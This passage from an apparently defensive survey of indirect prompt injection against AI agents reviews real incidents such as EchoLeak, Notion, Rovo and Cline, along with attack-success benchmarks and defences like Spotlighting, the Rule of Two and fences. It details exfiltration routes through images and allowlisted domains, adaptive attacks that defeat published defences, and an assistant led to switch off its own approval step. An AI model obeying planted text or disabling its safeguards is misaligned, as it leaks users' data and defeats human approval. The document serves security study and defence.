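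An attack with more stages does not necessarily do more harm. The survey lists four stages for EchoLeak and three for the January attack on Notion, because it counts an email waiting in a mailbox as persistence, but both attacks sent private data out through an image. The survey lists data theft in 13 of the 21 most recent cases. Seven of the 21 involved coding assistants, which can run code and often have access to credentials.

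### Evidence of criminal use

There is less evidence that criminals use prompt injection, and several of the press reports are based on a few pieces of original research. One is a search of the public web by Google, which Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered in April 2026 along with a report from the security company Forcepoint.

Google researchers searched for familiar injection phrases in Common Crawl, a web archive whose monthly snapshots each hold 2 to 3 billion pages. They had the company's Gemini model judge the intent of the matches, then reviewed the results by hand. Many of the planted instructions were pranks, advertising aimed at AI assistants, or attempts to keep agents off a site. A small number were meant to steal data, and some others to delete files. These were mostly crude and looked like experiments by individual site owners.

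The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying page counts. The search could also miss unfamiliar wording, and the archive leaves out most social media.

Other researchers have found planted text with a clearer criminal purpose. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* reported a scam page with hidden instructions meant to make an AI system approve its advertising. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. Such pages are good evidence of an attempt, but they do not show that any agent approved the advertising or made a payment.

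*Notes from Underground*, also published in July 2026, by the security company Proofpoint, examines the criminal market most closely. On closed criminal forums, Proofpoint found tools that plant instructions in emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. It considers the techniques experimental and was unsure whether agents would act on one of the PDF versions. It also suspects that most criminals have had little reason to switch, because deceiving people still works. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported the same trend in August, but it relies on Proofpoint's research and is not independent evidence.

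Confirmed losses are rarer still. Brodt and colleagues date the first real financial loss to November 2024, when someone persuaded an agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency. That person addressed the agent directly, so the case falls outside the third-party definition of prompt injection. The Cline release is a better example of an outsider causing an unauthorized change, although its payload was harmless.

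Public reports probably undercount data theft somewhat. An unauthorized software release is visible to everyone who installs it, whereas the victim of an attack like the one on Rovo would see nothing unusual in the chat. The number of thefts is therefore uncertain, but this is not evidence that there have been many.

### Similarities and differences

| Case | Where the text came in | How data or changes could leave | Gap in the checks | Known result |
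|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Image in the answer | Permitted sites included a usable Microsoft domain | Demonstration |
| Notion, 2025 | Uploaded PDF | Web search tool | Access controls did not limit destinations | Demonstration |
| Notion, 2026 | Uploaded résumé | Image in an edited page | Approval came after the edit | Demonstration |
| Rovo, file | Uploaded file | Tool for opening web addresses | Web-search switch did not cover the tool | Demonstration |
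| Rovo, link | Link to the chat | Image address | One click ran the attacker's prompt | Demonstration |
| Cline | GitHub issue | Shell, then a shared cache | Permissions did not cover the cache | Unauthorized release |
| Alibaba Cloud | Error response | Any network access the agent had | A valid certificate did not make the instructions safe | No known leak |

None of the five demonstrations of data theft needed a tool for sending mail or messages, so a gate on such tools alone would not have stopped any of them. In EchoLeak, the model only wrote an answer. The attacker behind the scam page that Unit 42 found wanted only a favourable verdict from the model.

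Lists of permitted destinations also failed in more than one product. EchoLeak went through a Microsoft domain on such a list. ForcedLeak, which Brodt and colleagues include in their survey, targeted Salesforce's Agentforce. Researchers showed that an attacker could pay $5 for an expired domain that was still on the product's list and use it to collect customer records.

The vendors' responses varied in scope. Cline removed the agent, which also closed any undiscovered attack routes. Notion's first response focused on planted text and links opened by the agent, and within four months PromptArmor had extracted data through the user's browser.

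All these attacks depended on a planner acting on an outsider's words. A flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, had similar consequences without that step. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes Manifold Security's finding that another browser extension could forge the click that starts one of the assistant's built-in tasks, and so make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The assistant did not check whether the click was real. Because the attack used no planted text, a planner that ignored every injected instruction would have been just as exposed.

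## How often planners follow planted instructions

A planner that ignored every injected instruction would have stopped nearly all the attacks described above. Nobody has shown that such a planner exists, although training has made these attacks much harder. How often a current planner follows injected instructions depends on the setting, the number of attempts and whether the attacker can change the text after each failed attempt.

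### Why planners confuse data with instructions

The planner reads the owner's request and the tools' output as one stream of tokens. The program labels each passage with its source, but the labels are tokens too, and the planner may ignore them.

AI companies want their models to rank instructions by source. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, summarizes several companies' published rules as a ranking. The company's safety rules come first, followed by the provider's system prompt, the developer's instructions and the user's messages. Tool outputs, web pages and uploaded files have no authority. Text from a lower-ranked source, however official it sounds, is not supposed to override an instruction from a higher-ranked one.

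The model learns this ranking from examples, as a tendency to give some passages more weight than others. Nothing enforces the ranking, and no separate step removes the influence of a stranger's text before the model chooses its next tool call.

Learning to ignore planted instructions is hard because data is supposed to affect what an agent does. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read a web page, then email Alice if the page is in English and Bob if it is not. The agent must use the page to choose between Alice and Bob, but nothing on the page should cause it to email Carol.

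Training examples also cover very little of what an attacker could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^250 possible messages of 50 tokens. Damianakis and Psounis argue that successful attacks are much less varied, because attackers reuse a few strategies, such as imitating a trusted source or supplying a reason to comply. They group these strategies into six classes, as a hypothesis that new attacks could disprove. If they are right, a model can learn to resist a strategy without seeing every wording of it, but it may still fail against a strategy that its training left out.

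### Training, marking and detection

Developers have three main ways to improve the planner's behavior or protect it from hostile text. The most direct is to train the model on conflicts between sources. In 2024, OpenAI researchers described an "instruction hierarchy". Using examples in which lower-ranked text contradicted higher-ranked instructions, they trained a model to respond as if the contradictory text were absent.

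StruQ, an academic method, reserves certain separators for the program, removes them from outside text, and trains the model to ignore instructions in the part marked as data. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers, making the answer to the real request more likely and the answer to the planted instruction less likely.

Marking untrusted text makes it easier to recognize. In Microsoft's Spotlighting, the program marks outside text throughout, for example by placing a special character between the words, and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text. An attacker cannot get around this defense simply by imitating the end of the document, because the mark runs through all of the outside text. In Microsoft's own tests, which used a fixed set of attacks, Spotlighting reduced attack success from more than 50% to below 2%.

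Detectors screen text before or while the planner reads it. Some are separate models that judge only the text. Others monitor the planner's internal activity for signs that its task has changed, which requires access that companies rarely give users of their models.

A detector has to be very accurate because attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 emails contain an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary mail. In 10,000 emails, it will flag about 10 attacks and 100 harmless messages. If the owner loosens the detector to avoid these false alarms, more attacks will get through.

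He and colleagues see a shared weakness in all three approaches, which depend on recognizing hostile text by its content. In their experiments, many defences stopped nearly all attacks that used well-known templates but gave limited protection when the attacker presented the request as part of a routine procedure.

### AgentDojo

Many later studies, including the one by He and colleagues, test defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel service and a bank. Its designers combined 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to produce 629 security test cases.

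In each security case, the agent works on an ordinary task while one of its tools returns planted text. Software then checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved, for example by looking for a payment in the simulated bank account. Researchers also record how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack. Without this measurement, an agent that refused to do anything would get a perfect security score.

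Attack success rates can differ widely between settings. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested AgentDojo's standard attack against Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. The attack succeeded in 20.3% of cases overall, but in 12.1% of cases in the office workspace and 52.3% in the bank. A more tailored attack raised the overall rate to 33.8%. That attack succeeded 11.2% of the time against GLM-5.1 and 41.1% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

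An attack success rate measures a particular combination of model, tasks and attack. The rate can also be low for reasons unrelated to the planner's resistance, such as a tool failing before the attack could finish.

### Attackers who adapt

Until late 2025, researchers usually tested a new defence against existing attacks. That October, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which they designed attacks specifically for each defence. Their automated attacks generated a text, measured how close it came to success, and used the result to improve the next attempt. Human attackers also took part.

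Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%. The developers of most of these defences had reported rates near zero. Some of the 12 were meant to stop jailbreaking, but the list also included Spotlighting, StruQ, a version of SecAlign and several detectors. The result applies to the defences as tested and does not give a failure rate for the models that companies sell today. But it means that a near-zero score against fixed attacks is only weak evidence that a defence works.

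He and colleagues later adapted this method to test their own defence, AttriGuard, and others that had done well against fixed attacks. The other defences let through between 29.5% and 82.0% of the new attacks. AttriGuard, which tests whether the agent would still make a call if the outside text had less influence, let through 6.6% with Google's Gemini 2.5 as the planner. It had let through none of the fixed attacks.

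The 6.6% figure is encouraging, but it comes from the defence's own designers. The earlier near-zero results that Nasr and colleagues overturned also came from designers testing their own defences. However, He and colleagues gave their adaptive attacker complete knowledge of the defence and the user's task, and let it see the agent's inputs and outputs. They consider such an attacker unlikely in the real world.

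The largest public red-teaming competition for AI agents (red-teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its flaws) attracted 1.8 million submissions. Andy Zou and colleagues reported in 2025 that more than 60,000 of them, or about 3%, successfully made an agent violate its rules. Yet nearly every agent broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts, so the low average success rate offered little protection against someone who kept trying. The competition included attacks by the user as well as attacks through outside content.

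The organizers turned the results into the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) describes it as one of the industry's standard private tests. The organizers keep most of it secret to reduce misuse and to stop developers from tuning their models to it, so outsiders cannot easily check a company's score.

Damianakis and Psounis report that in two other public competitions, one about an email assistant, about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their goal. Attackers in the email competition favoured strategies that common benchmarks seldom include, so a model with a good benchmark score may do worse against people who choose their own approach.

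### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies publish their safety test results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's figures best show how much the results depend on the test conditions. VentureBeat reported several figures from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) reported one from the June card for Claude Fable 5.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Added safeguards | Attack success |
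|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding | 200 | None | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | None | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | None | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | On | 57.1% |

Opus 4.6 was the planner in every row. In the screen tests it used extended thinking, meaning that it reasoned at length before acting. In the last row, an attacker with 200 attempts usually succeeded on a screen even with the safeguards on, so a buyer who saw only the coding result would wrongly conclude that Opus 4.6 was immune.

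In Anthropic's coding tests, which allowed 200 attempts per scenario, attackers who adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The 0.41% could be the share of individual attempts that succeeded, in which case a persistent attacker could still do well. If it is instead the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the result shows much stronger resistance.

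The fivefold improvement on coding does not extend to every setting. In its summary of the same card, Anthropic describes the underlying model as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and another predecessor in resisting attacks on agents. Anthropic also reports the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

OpenAI separates direct injection, which comes from the person using the model, from indirect injection, which is the kind that concerns agents. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones in results that OpenAI published in October. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded nearly 300 times as often (2.87% compared with 0.01%), and the indirect rate is the relevant one for a mail assistant.

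*GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article from the German IT company ctsd, gives a failure rate of 8.5% for the larger GPT-6 Astra on indirect attacks through files, emails, web pages and databases, and 4.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The figures for Astra and Sol may come from different attacks, so the gap between them does not establish that Sol is the safer planner.

How often attacks succeed also depends on the kind of tool. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 in OpenAI's tests of connectors, which link the model to outside services, but 0.910 in tests of function calls, which run the developer's own tools. The second score means that about 9% of the attacks succeeded.

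OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 describes a test in which testers placed known attacks in a tool's output and checked whether the model followed them. This measures resistance to a fixed set of attacks, a kind of score that Nasr and colleagues found unreliable. Anthropic's adaptive tests come closer to what a determined attacker would do.

Evidence on Google's Gemini 4 comes from PromptArmor, a security company that sells protection against these attacks. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark tests models on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark in which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. The lack of successful attacks in other benchmarks is a good sign for the model, but the new attacks exposed failures that earlier sets had missed.

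Anthropic and OpenAI both released newer models in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the figures above describe earlier planners.

### LivePI

Simulated tests can miss problems in the software around a model. For LivePI, published in May 2026, Zhao and colleagues installed OpenClaw, the self-hosted agent, on a real virtual machine. They gave it working email and chat accounts, a web browser, local files and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. All the accounts belonged to the researchers.

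They then tested 169 attacks with each of five models as the planner. The attackers' goals included sending an outsider a summary of the private inbox. They counted an attack as successful only if the planted text influenced the agent and the attacker achieved the goal. A language model judged each case, and the researchers also checked records such as sent mail and wallet transactions.

| Planner | Group chat (15 cases) | Email (50) | Local documents (50) | Code repositories (4) | Public web posts (50) | All 169 cases |
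|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 100% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 29.6% |

Every attack through group chat succeeded, even when the sender had no permission to message the agent privately. The researchers traced this at least partly to OpenClaw, which labeled messages from any group member as the user's. Training a model to rank instructions by source does little good if the program mislabels the source.

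This one fault has a large effect on the overall failure rates. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 18 cases, 15 of them in group chat. In the other 154 cases, it failed 3 times (1.9%), while GPT-5.3-Codex failed 31 times (20.1%). The overall rates of 10.7% and 27.2% therefore understate the difference between the two planners, though they accurately describe how often each would have failed for an owner who ran it in OpenClaw.

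Zhao and colleagues also combined a filter on incoming text with a check on every tool call. With both in place, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model they tested this way. The check interrupted 9 of 899 calls on ordinary tasks. They wrote the rules with these attacks in mind and do not claim that the protection is general.

LivePI's attacks did not adapt, and its published rates do not show how much the results would vary across repeated runs. Four repository cases are too few for a precise rate. The email results are more informative, but the 2% rate for Opus 4.6 is still only one success in 50 cases.

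### Repeated attempts

A success rate for one attempt can sound reassuring until the attacker tries again. The arithmetic is the same as for a planner that keeps proposing forbidden calls to a gate. If each of k attempts succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

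With a 1% rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If planners follow planted instructions a tenth as often, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That is a serious obstacle only if attempts are expensive, and an email costs almost nothing to send.

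Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off. Given Opus 4.6's 17.8% rate on the first attempt, it predicts about 79% after 8 attempts and practically 100% after 200, but VentureBeat reported 78.6% after 200.

This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a planner's average failure rate is 1%. If the rate is 1% in every scenario, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed 63% of the time. But if the planner always fails in one scenario out of 100 and never fails in the other 99, the average is still 1%, and repeating the attack in a random scenario doesn't raise the chance of success above 1%. Most real systems are probably somewhere between these extremes, so the formula tends to overstate the risk from simple repetition.

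A success rate measured on first attempts underestimates the risk from an attacker who learns from each failure. An attack may have almost no chance on the first attempt but be very likely to work by the hundredth, after many corrections. An owner can lower the odds by blocking a sender after the first suspicious message, if someone notices it.

For these reasons, measuring the success rate after k attempts requires a test in which attackers make k attempts and are allowed to adapt. Even then, a result of 0% after 200 attempts does not prove that the true rate is zero.

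### How rare is rare enough?

One argument for relying on training is that failure rates have fallen quickly. Fable 5's rate on adaptive coding attacks was a fifth of its predecessor's, Opus 4.6 resisted 49 of LivePI's 50 email attacks, and the public challenge against an assistant running on Opus 4.6 ended after about 6,000 failed attempts. Real attackers also usually have less information than those in adaptive tests. He et al. describe a realistic attacker as someone who does not know the agent's design or the user's task and cannot see how the agent responds.

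Under those conditions the risk to one person can be small. If a mail assistant receives five attack emails a year and each has an independent 0.4% chance of success, the owner's risk is about 2% a year. Many people would accept that for an agent whose mistakes are easy to correct. They already accept that human assistants sometimes fall for fraud. A planner that refuses too much outside content also has a drawback, since it fails at legitimate work.

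The opposing view is that an average over many messages is the wrong measure when an attacker chooses which message to send. An attacker can buy access to the same product, test messages on a private copy, and send the victim only one that worked. That single message has a much higher chance of success than 0.4%. It may also work on everyone else who uses the same planner. Even at a 2% annual risk per user, a product with a million users would have about 20,000 compromised mailboxes a year.

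This argument holds even if some planners are hard to fool, as long as an attacker can find and repeat a failure and the loss would be too serious to accept even once. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement that developers can contain prompt injection but not solve it. They also report that practitioners work on the assumption that no model behaviour makes an agent with the full lethal trifecta safe.

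People disagree partly because they have different agents in mind. If an assistant can only show its owner a summary, and the display can't leak data, a failure usually means a misleading paragraph, and a failure rate of 0.4% may well be good enough. The mail assistant can send payslips to any address, and nobody can recall them. The case against relying on training is much stronger for that agent, because the low failure rates come from tests in which the attacker didn't choose how many attempts to make.

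## Taking away the untrusted input, the read or the write

An owner who cannot rely on the planner can limit what a misled planner is able to do. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a blog post from October of that year, gives developers a simple rule for this. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
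- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session begins when the agent restarts with a fresh context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not act unsupervised. A person should approve its actions, or the developer should validate them in another reliable way. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

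### Three versions of the mail assistant

The mail assistant has all three properties, as does the email bot in Meta's example. The assistant's developer can make it comply with the rule by removing any one of them.

To remove the untrusted input (A), the assistant opens only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends. The owner then gets no summaries of mail from anyone else, including new clients and delivery companies. A sender's address is also weak evidence of who wrote the text, because a friend may forward a stranger's message or lose control of the account.

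Without B (access to private data), the assistant has nothing private to disclose. Taking away the mailbox search is not enough, because new mail is private too. Meta suggests running an agent without B in a test environment. A more useful version might answer mail sent to a public enquiries address that receives nothing confidential, but it would no longer be a personal assistant.

If the developer restricts C instead, the assistant can still read and search everything, but it can send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Summaries are unaffected, but the owner has to approve each reply to a stranger. The trusted recipients have to come from the current request. If the whole address book were trusted, planted text could still cause the assistant to send the payslips to a colleague the user did not name.

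For this assistant, restricting C inconveniences the owner least, and it works even after hostile text has reached the planner. Meta does not require an agent to give up writing altogether. It counts an agent that can email a few approved people as having only A and B, even though that agent still communicates externally.

### Changing the pair during a session

An agent can also move from one pair to another. In Meta's example, it starts with A and C, browsing the internet without access to private data. Before it opens an internal system, software disables its outside communication, which leaves it with A and B. The switch has to be one-way because the agent's context now contains both untrusted text and private data.

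*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) studies a stricter switch called a fence. Software revokes every tool that planted text might cause the agent to call, before or when the agent first reads untrusted input. The mail assistant would lose its send tool when it opened the first new message, and the program would refuse any later request to send.

Dongol's earlier paper, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, explains why the timing of a lock matters. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's email, then reads a secret, then locks its send tool. Text planted in the email can make the agent send the secret before the lock takes effect. If the agent locks the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, the secret is safe, but the planted text can still make it send out private material already in its memory. Locking the tool before reading the email prevents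 both leaks.

The agent reads untrusted text before Meta's switch and private data after it, so the switch prevents leaks only if the agent starts with no private data. Until the switch, planted text can also make the agent post or submit things the user never asked for.

Dongol used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that a fence gives an agent "relative integrity". This property compares the agent with a copy that has the same plan and controls but never obeys planted text. The agent has relative integrity if planted text can only make it do things that the copy could also do after reading some other outside text. For example, an agent asked to pay an invoice could obey a planted instruction to change the payee and still meet this standard, because the copy would make the same payment if the invoice named the attacker as payee. The agent would fail the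 standard if it obeyed an instruction to make a second payment. The standard therefore does not protect against false data in the invoice.

The proof also requires that software fix the agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted text, that each obeyed instruction produce a single tool call, and that nothing restore the revoked tools during the session. The mail assistant's planner chooses each call as it goes, so the proof does not cover it, although a fence would still disable its send tool.

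A fence can block a lot of legitimate work. The assistant could not read a message and then reply to it. It might not even be able to send a partner the owner's flight number, because it has to find the number in the mailbox, where anyone can put text. Dongol similarly notes that a calendar is not a trusted source if it accepts invitations from outsiders. A control that refused every call would pass Dongol's security test, so a developer has to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

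The owner can restore the send tool by starting a fresh session, as long as nothing the stranger wrote carries over. Clearing the visible conversation is not enough if the agent also keeps a memory. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent handles emails in a loop and gets its tools back for each new email while the previous one is still in its context. An attacker who planted instructions in the earlier email can then get the agent to use the restored tools.

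### When an allowed write removes the limit

Any such limit is useless if the agent can switch it off. Dongol analyses a published flaw in a coding assistant that had to ask the user before running a command but could edit the project's files without asking. Those files included the assistant's own settings, one of which turned off the approval step. Planted text could therefore lead the assistant to change that setting and then run a command without the user's approval.

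Withdrawing permission for the command would not have fixed this, because the edit would have restored that permission. Dongol proves that either of two other changes would work. The first is a fence that stops the assistant from editing its settings after the first untrusted read and switches off any automatic approval that was already on. The second is to make the settings inaccessible to the assistant at all times. The vendor's changes resemble the second option, since the assistant now asks the user before it edits the project's settings.

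The same problem can arise with any setting that controls what an agent may do. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security company Sophos, McKerchar advises treating every change to an agent's tools, credentials or network rules as a high-privilege action that the agent can propose but a person must approve.

### What counts as a write

A developer who applies the Rule of Two has to decide which tools give an agent property C, and the tools' names can be misleading. Fetching a web page can send data out as well as read it in, because the data can be put in the page's address, which sites commonly log, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains.

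Posting a comment can disclose data to everyone who can see the comment, and sometimes to others. Willison (2024) described how a chat program may automatically fetch a posted link to show a preview. If the link contains private data, fetching it sends the data to the site's owner. Limiting the agent to posting in one private channel that only trusted colleagues can read would not prevent this.

The effect of editing a shared file depends on who can open it. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page for a restricted version of ChatGPT, advises administrators not to enable a write action, even in a trusted app, unless they can confirm that an attacker could not see the result. Read actions carry less risk of sending data to an attacker, but they can supply the data that the attacker wants to steal.

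Saving to memory sends nothing out at the time, but planted text may return in a later session in which the agent has its write tools back. McKerchar compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor that loads in every session, and recommends logging memory writes as security events. Ordinary files can also influence later sessions. In one task from *AgentTrap* (2026), a benchmark for add-on packages called skills, a helper program creates a hidden configuration file that can do this.

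Meta's wording does not settle whether writing to memory counts as changing state. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary with the same title as Meta's post, asks whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state. It should include any state that outlasts the session, because otherwise untrusted input can carry over into a fresh session. Lockdown Mode does not change how ChatGPT's memory works, so it limits sending data out but not everything that Meta's C might cover.

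Some companies automatically block forbidden combinations of permissions. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a policy under which an agent that can read a database may not also send external email or make web requests. If an agent has such a combination, software removes its permission to communicate externally. The policy is easy to check, but it covers only the permissions it names. A tool that posts to a public website would still be allowed unless someone had classified it as external communication.

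It is harder for an attacker to get around a limit on what an injection can do. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a check called Safe Url, which tries to detect when a request would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. The same check covers page visits and bookmarks in OpenAI's browser and searches in its research tool. If it detects a possible leak, it blocks the request or shows the user the data and asks for confirmation. Because the check relies on detection, it can miss a leak that disabling the connection would have prevented.

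### Limiting tools and limiting destinations

A complete list of write tools doesn't settle how to handle the ones a task needs. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) measured how much protection comes from limiting an agent's tools alone. The experiment ran each of 249 attack cases from AgentDojo's bank and Slack simulations three times, with GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, as the planner. The agent ran on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that blocked calls to any tool the agent had not been given.

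The attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent had every tool, and 7% of the time when it had only the tools its task needed. In about half of the attacks that still succeeded, the user's task required a payment tool, and the agent used it to pay the attacker.

Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker needed. With all the tools available, the script succeeded in 248 cases. Restricting the tool list stopped 181 of these and let 67 (27%) through. The 27% figure is a better measure of the restriction itself, because the 7% figure also depends on how often GPT-4o mini obeyed the planted text. Both figures are a best case, because Alhindi took each tool list from the benchmark's own solution to the task. A developer who does not know the task in advance would have to allow more tools.

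Limiting recipients can stop many of the remaining attacks. Dongol models an AgentDojo case in which a bill tells the agent to also pay the attacker. The following table compares a tool list, a fence and a list of approved payees, assuming the honest biller is on the payee list.

| Limit | Honest bill | Extra payment to the attacker | Second payment to the honest biller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tools the task needs | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
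| Fence at the first untrusted read | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Approved payees only | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |

The payee list is the most practical of these for paying bills, but it limits only where the money goes. Dongol found a similar gap in an agent that may fetch one approved web address with no data attached. The agent cannot leak anything, but planted text can still make it fetch the page when the user hasn't asked it to. A list of approved recipients also doesn't restrict what the agent sends, so it could send an approved auditor the wrong file.

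Lists of permitted web domains can also fail because a permitted domain may forward requests or change hands, as in the EchoLeak and ForcedLeak cases. OpenAI checks exact addresses instead. According to Stan Ventures' *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT link access after data leak risk*, OpenAI's agents automatically load only addresses that a separate index has already found on the public web. That index is unlikely to contain an address that the planner has just composed from someone's private data. For addresses outside the index, the agent may need the user's confirmation or have to avoid the link.

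Lockdown Mode goes further and removes most outside connections. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT browses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The user loses agent mode, deep research, file downloads and images from the web, among other features. Planted text in a stored page or an uploaded file can still distort an answer, and OpenAI does not guarantee that data won't leak, partly because some apps may remain connected.

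### Agents that pass text to each other

The Rule of Two is also easy to misapply when several agents work together. Alhindi built a simulated accounts office with five agents. One reads suppliers' email, another checks invoices against the firm's records, and the other three approve payments, make them and coordinate the work. Each agent has at most two of Meta's properties.

The team as a whole takes in untrusted input, reads private data and has write access. Agents pass text to one another directly and through a shared ledger, so a stranger's words can reach an agent that sees private records and can act on them. Before the system ran, Alhindi's software found these routes by tracing where untrusted text and private data could go.

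To test the result, Alhindi put a malicious email in the team's mailbox, sent from a supplier's usual address as if an attacker had taken over the account. The planted note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of those the coordinator changed the supplier's bank details. No payment went to the attacker, because the team had approved each invoice with the old account number, but the next payment would have gone to whatever account was on file.

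Alhindi then replaced the agent that read email with a parser, an ordinary program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the note reached no agent and no bank details changed. The parser removes nearly all the untrusted input, although an attacker can still put a false total on an invoice. It works because the team needs only a few fixed fields. Such a parser would not help the mail assistant, which has to read a whole message to summarize it.

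### Objections to the rule

Meta's original diagram labelled every permitted pair "safe". In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) praised the rule but objected to that label for the pair A and C, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. He added that an exception for this pair would undermine the rule's simplicity.

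Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B can write and communicate freely only where nothing important is at stake, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

This answer makes the rule consistent, but it also makes B much broader than many developers would assume. The owner's email account counts as a sensitive system because an attacker could use it to send fraudulent messages to the owner's friends. An assistant that reads strangers' mail and can write to anyone from that account therefore has all three properties, even if it cannot see any private data. A developer who took B to mean only private data would count only two properties and conclude that the assistant could run unsupervised.

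McKerchar objects that people want agents that read their data, understand outside information and take action, and calls this combination "the architectural cost of usefulness". McKerchar says that pilot projects have failed because their agents were too restricted to be useful, but gives no figures. Meta partly agrees. It expects the rule to fit some popular uses poorly, such as agents that work in the background, where asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

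The objection is strongest for an agent that must act on what strangers write, such as one that answers customers or pays bills. It is weaker when an agent needs all three properties for only some requests. If the mail assistant's program enabled the send tool only for requests that need it, the owner would keep most of the benefit.

In Alhindi's tests without an attack, the agent completed 68% of its tasks when it had every tool and 58% when it had only those it needed. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks the experiment could easily have missed a real drop in performance from restricting the tools.

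Meta describes the Rule of Two as a supplement to least privilege, the older principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. An assistant that can search ten years of mail but cannot send anything satisfies the rule, even though it has far more access than it needs to summarize one morning's messages. If its display leaked data through an image, as in several of the reported cases, an attacker could obtain anything in the mailbox. An assistant with access to only that morning's mail could leak far less.

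## Fixing the plan before untrusted text is read, and tracking where data came from

Under the Rule of Two, the mail assistant must lose one of its three properties or work under supervision. It could keep all three if software limited what planted text can change. One way is to choose which tools the agent will call before it reads anything a stranger wrote. Another is to label every piece of data with how trustworthy it is and who may read it, and to block tool calls that would misuse the data. Several recent systems combine these approaches.

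### The two-model pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, stores the untrusted text in variables and gives the privileged model only their names.

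A request to summarize the latest email would run like this:

1. The privileged model calls the mail tool, and the controller stores the email as VAR1.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1. The controller sends the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2.

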